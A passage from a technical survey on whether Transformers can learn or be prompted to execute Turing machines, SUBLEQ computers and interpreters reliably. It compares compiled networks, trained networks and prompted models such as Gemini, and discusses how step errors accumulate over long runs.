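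To prove that such a loss can work for Transformers, the researchers use ALTA to compile a universal Turing machine. They store the program in the embeddings of extra prompt tokens, and the remaining weights form an interpreter. Describing the network for an n-bit program takes n bits plus a constant. As the limits on time and memory rise, the lowest possible total comes within a constant of what the best computable description method could achieve. This constant includes the interpreter, so the guarantee is weak for small tasks. If the program were stored in the feed-forward weights instead, the width would have to grow in proportion to n, and comparable methods would need on the order of n² bits to describe the weights.

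Gradient descent, the standard training method, improves weights in small steps and needs a loss that changes smoothly, so the researchers treat each weight as a probability distribution. A weight that can vary without harming the predictions takes few bits to describe. Weights also take fewer bits if they cluster around a few shared values, as they do in compiled networks.

The experiment used parity rather than the universal machine. The researchers trained Transformers from random weights and compared them with one that started from weights compiled for parity.

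| Starting weights | Loss | Bits for the network | Bits for the training answers | Training accuracy | Accuracy beyond the training lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | standard | – | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| random | short description | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| compiled | short description | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the networks that started from random weights learned almost nothing that carried over to longer strings. The compiled network has the lower loss because its description is more than 3,000 times shorter, but training failed to find it.

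To see why, the researchers trained a two-layer network to reproduce its input, and it failed in the same way. The prior, which should have had several narrow peaks for the weights to cluster around, collapsed into a single peak. Other optimisers might avoid this, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that training will find the weights a theorem identifies as best. Musat's theorem on weight norms doesn't establish that either.

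### Learning single steps of a machine

A trace of the machine's steps gives the network far more feedback than a parity label, which provides only one bit for a whole string. The trace also breaks the task into pieces that a single pass can handle. In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers on traces in which each line copies the previous tape with a few small changes.

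One experiment used ten random machines with 5 states and 15 symbols, so each transition table had 75 entries. For each machine, a Transformer learned to predict one step from a random state, head position and tape of 2 to 50 symbols. It had to output the transition and then the whole next configuration. The models remained almost perfect on tapes two to three times as long as those in training.

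A table of 75 entries is easy to learn from so many examples, so most of the difficulty is in copying the rest of the tape. Hou and colleagues used a position code called Hard-ALiBi, in which some attention heads attend only to the last few tokens and others attend to all tokens but get no information about position. They also prove that a Transformer can simulate a machine by finding where the last n symbols it wrote occurred before and continuing from there. Unlike the compiled log, which uses addresses, this method looks up symbols by content, and it fails if those n symbols occurred more than once before.

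A tape of 100 random symbols from an alphabet of 15 has less than a 1% chance of containing any five-symbol string twice. But a parentheses machine often runs on tapes such as `((((((((`, where every symbol is the same. If the trained models copy by content, matching nearby symbols to find their place, their success on random tapes may not carry over to repetitive ones.

The test also stops after one step. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right completes only 37% of runs of 1,000 steps, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that accumulating errors could make longer runs fail. They did test full calculations in arithmetic, where models trained on numbers of up to 50 digits added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy and multiplied them by one- or three-digit numbers with 97% accuracy. These models did far better than earlier ones that wrote out their steps in other formats, but an exact addition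 algorithm would make no mistakes at 100 digits, and some training runs generalised much worse than others.

*Can You Train a Computer?* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) went from single steps to complete programs. Papailiopoulos had worked on the compiled SUBLEQ network of Giannou and colleagues and wanted to know whether gradient descent could find such weights. A student's earlier attempt had failed. In the new attempt, the coding agent Claude Code did the engineering and Papailiopoulos guided it.

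The result is a standard Transformer with 4.9 million weights, six layers and a width of 256. It simulates a computer with 32 memory cells of 8 bits, which hold both program and data. The cells and the program counter make up 33 tokens. The network was trained only on single steps, mostly of random programs. It correctly predicted all of about 3,700 new steps. When applied in a loop, it gave the right result in more than 99.5% of about 800 runs of programs for multiplication, division, square roots and Fibonacci numbers. The longest correct run took 61 steps to find the square root of 100.

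The computer has 256³³, or about 3 × 10⁷⁹, possible configurations, so the network can't have memorised them and must have learned something close to the SUBLEQ rule. Nearly all of its remaining mistakes are in cells that should have stayed the same. The compiled network keeps those cells unchanged by design, but the trained one has to learn to copy them, about 30 at each step.

Copying also caused trouble during training. Only two of the 33 tokens change in a step, so a network that repeats its input gets 94% of the tokens right. To discourage this shortcut, the loss weighted the changed tokens 100 times as heavily as the others. The network learned to subtract and jump, but the weighting may also have penalized copying errors too lightly for it to learn to copy perfectly.

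A model that executes 3,700 steps in a row correctly could still have an error rate of up to about 0.08%, at which more than half of all 1,000-step runs would fail. No such estimate is necessary for a compiled network, because a proof covers every configuration.

An early version had a separate token for each of 65,000 values, and Papailiopoulos considers the switch to bytes perhaps the most important reason training worked. A second agent, Codex, tried 24-bit numbers. Its best network handled jumps and write addresses well but often got large values wrong, and it never reached the required 99%. It also relied on SUBLEQ logic that Codex had written into the surrounding code, so it doesn't count as a trained computer.

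### A trained interpreter

In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a larger network to run programs given in its prompt, as the universal networks described earlier do. The network has 59.5 million weights and ten layers, and it interprets MicroPy, a small language with procedures, conditions and recursion. MicroPy has no built-in arithmetic, so programs compute with strings of bits.

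Each training example is one step of a run, in which the network either looks something up, such as the current value of a variable, or replaces an expression with a simpler one. For instance, it replaces a conditional with one of its branches once the condition is known to be true or false. There are finitely many kinds of step, and a special generator ensures that rare ones appear in the training data. The network trained on about 490 billion tokens.

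A separate program inserts each predicted step into the context and deletes intermediate results that are no longer needed. The context therefore grows with the memory in use rather than with the running time, much like the summarised log.

The training programs were random, and their traces had at most 128 lines. Xu and colleagues then tested the network on human-written programs that added and multiplied binary numbers or looked for values that satisfy a logical formula. The network predicted every token correctly, including in traces of up to 7,552 lines, about 60 times as long as the longest training trace.

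Among the trained networks here, this one comes closest to a compiled interpreter, since the test programs are new, much longer and unlike the random ones. But each step still had to fit into the 4,096 tokens that the network saw in training, however long the trace. The result shows reliable execution over many steps, while Hou and colleagues tested longer tapes over a single step. Neither experiment shows that a trained network can run reliably for many steps on longer tapes.

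### Adding an algorithm to a pretrained model

Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game*, fine-tuned the pretrained 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-7B on traces from 18 tasks. Python programs generated the traces while solving each problem. The traces have three features based on Turing machines: they list every step in a single sequence, keep each step as small as possible, and copy out the values a step needs before using them.

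The copying helps because a language model can't overwrite its tape, so the values it needs lie further back as the text grows. Copying them next to the current step lets the model find them in one operation and compute with them in another. A compiled network separates its attention lookup from its transition table in the same way.

After training on short problems, the model reached 97.0% on short additions, 92.5% on medium ones and 86.5% on long ones. Two earlier trace formats reached only 24% and 35% on the long additions. Hua and colleagues also removed one feature at a time. These are the accuracies on long problems for three kinds of algorithm:

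| Algorithm | All three features | Without small steps | Without the full sequence | Without copied values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enumeration | 92.6% | 69.0% | 58.8% | 63.6% |
| recursion | 87.0% | 32.0% | 30.8% | 84.8% |
| greedy search | 62.0% | 16.0% | 11.2% | 30.8% |

The format of the trace clearly matters, but the fine-tuned model doesn't behave like a compiled machine. It gets more than one in eight long additions wrong, so it has learned only a good approximation. Hua and colleagues found that attention concentrates on the copied values when the model writes a result. This resembles a machine reading its tape, but it doesn't show how the model computes the result from those values.

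A compiled network can also be used to train another model. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) used Tracr to compile three programs, one to count a letter, one to add two numbers and one to check several kinds of parentheses. Each kind only has to balance separately, so `[(])` is acceptable. They then fine-tuned GPT-2-large so that a linear projection of its vectors matched the compiled network's vectors layer by layer. Other loss terms rewarded correct answers and kept the model's predictions on ordinary web text close to the original ones.

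On problems like those in training, the model scored 99.9% on parentheses, 99.2% on counting and 95.0% on addition. Ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better on all three. The differences were larger on unfamiliar problems:

| Test | With compiled teacher | Without |
|---|---|---|
| parentheses, almost balanced | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| parentheses, three times as long | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| parentheses, one more kind | 99.1% | 84.3% |
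| counting, three times as long | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| addition, long chains of carries | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| addition, four-digit numbers | 0.9% | 6.6% |

Vergara-Browne and Soto checked whether the model uses the variables it copied from the teacher. Noise in the directions that hold these variables reduced accuracy much more than noise in random directions, so the model depends on them. But for counting and addition, it evidently didn't learn to compute these variables on unfamiliar inputs. Some of the tests go beyond what the compiled programs can handle, and each experiment used a single random seed. Even so, the scores on longer counting problems show that matching the teacher on the training distribution guarantees little about performance outside it.

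### A universal machine in a prompt

Schuurmans and colleagues changed no weights. They translated Neary and Woods's universal machine, which has 15 states and 2 symbols, into a Lag system. The machine's 30 table entries became 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, because each symbol in the string may also have to carry the state and the signals that move the tape head. Sixteen of the rules append two symbols, and the rest append one.

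They put the rules into a prompt for Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001. In each call, the model receives this prompt followed by the first two symbols of the string, and returns the symbols to append. Simple software stores the string and moves the window along one place. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always outputs its most likely token, and fixed all random seeds.

After some experimentation, they found a prompt with which the model applied all 2,027 rules correctly when each was checked separately. Each step of the Lag system depends only on the two symbols at the front, so the rules cover every case that can arise in a run of any length. By induction, every run is correct as long as the model always gives the same answer to the same input. This check is like exhaustively testing a compiled transition module, and it is much stronger evidence than a sample of successful runs.

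However, this only shows that the model can follow rules given in a prompt. The model has to find one of 2,027 rules and copy its result, which a lookup table could also do. It never has to keep track of a tape, because the software supplies the two relevant symbols each time. The system would also be extremely slow, because every step of the Lag system takes a separate call to the model.

### How long prompted models run without an error

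In a harder test, Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave models the rules of 100 random 2-tag systems, the kind of system that Rogozhin's small universal machines simulate. The models had to write out the complete string after every step, for up to 30 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes in 94% of runs, compared with 86% for Grok 3, 69% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for GPT-4.1.

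If errors were independent, a 94% success rate over 30 steps would mean an error in about 0.2% of steps, and half of all runs would fail within about 340 steps. Wu and colleagues let Gemini continue on ten of the systems for up to 1,000 steps. It failed on all ten, at step 16 at the earliest and step 683 at the latest.

Their conclusion that such failures are inevitable for models that generate one token after another is too strong. Compiled networks also generate one token after another and make no errors within their limits. Xu and colleagues' trained network got through thousands of lines in the same way. The failures come from the error rate per step, which differs greatly between models. The models in this test date from early 2025, so the step counts don't describe the limits of current ones.

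Gemini's accuracy also depended on how many symbols each step deleted, which suggests that it had learned an approximation. Accuracy was stable when each step deleted between two and nine symbols, fell steadily from ten upwards, and was close to zero above fifteen. A rule that deletes sixteen symbols is no more complicated than one that deletes two, but it requires more exact counting. Replacing the letters with digits, Greek letters or special characters made little difference, so the model wasn't relying on familiar strings.

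Tests from 2026 use longer chains of operations, though not Turing machines. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) has a language model compute MD5, a digital fingerprint of a message, through 196 tool calls that depend on one another. One wrong bit is very likely to ruin the fingerprint, so the final answer is a strict check on the whole run. A model that got each call right 99% of the time would finish only 14% of runs without an error. The paper presents its result as evidence that errors need not accumulate this way. For exact arithmetic on large numbers, it samples each basic operation several times and compares the answers to make the model more reliable.

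*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models, Sol and Opus, on chains of binary operations. At each step, the model had to work out the operation from examples and then carry it out. With 15 steps and no tools, Sol solved all ten problems and Opus solved six. Both lost accuracy on longer chains. When they could write code and have an interpreter run it, both solved all ten 15-step problems, and their accuracy stayed far more stable as the chains grew.

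In Qiao and colleagues' arithmetic test, tools reduced GLM-4.5-Air's mathematical mistakes from 341 to 126. But the better a model does with such tools, the less we can infer from its score about whether it could run a machine by itself, because with an interpreter the model only has to state the procedure correctly and ordinary software carries out the steps.
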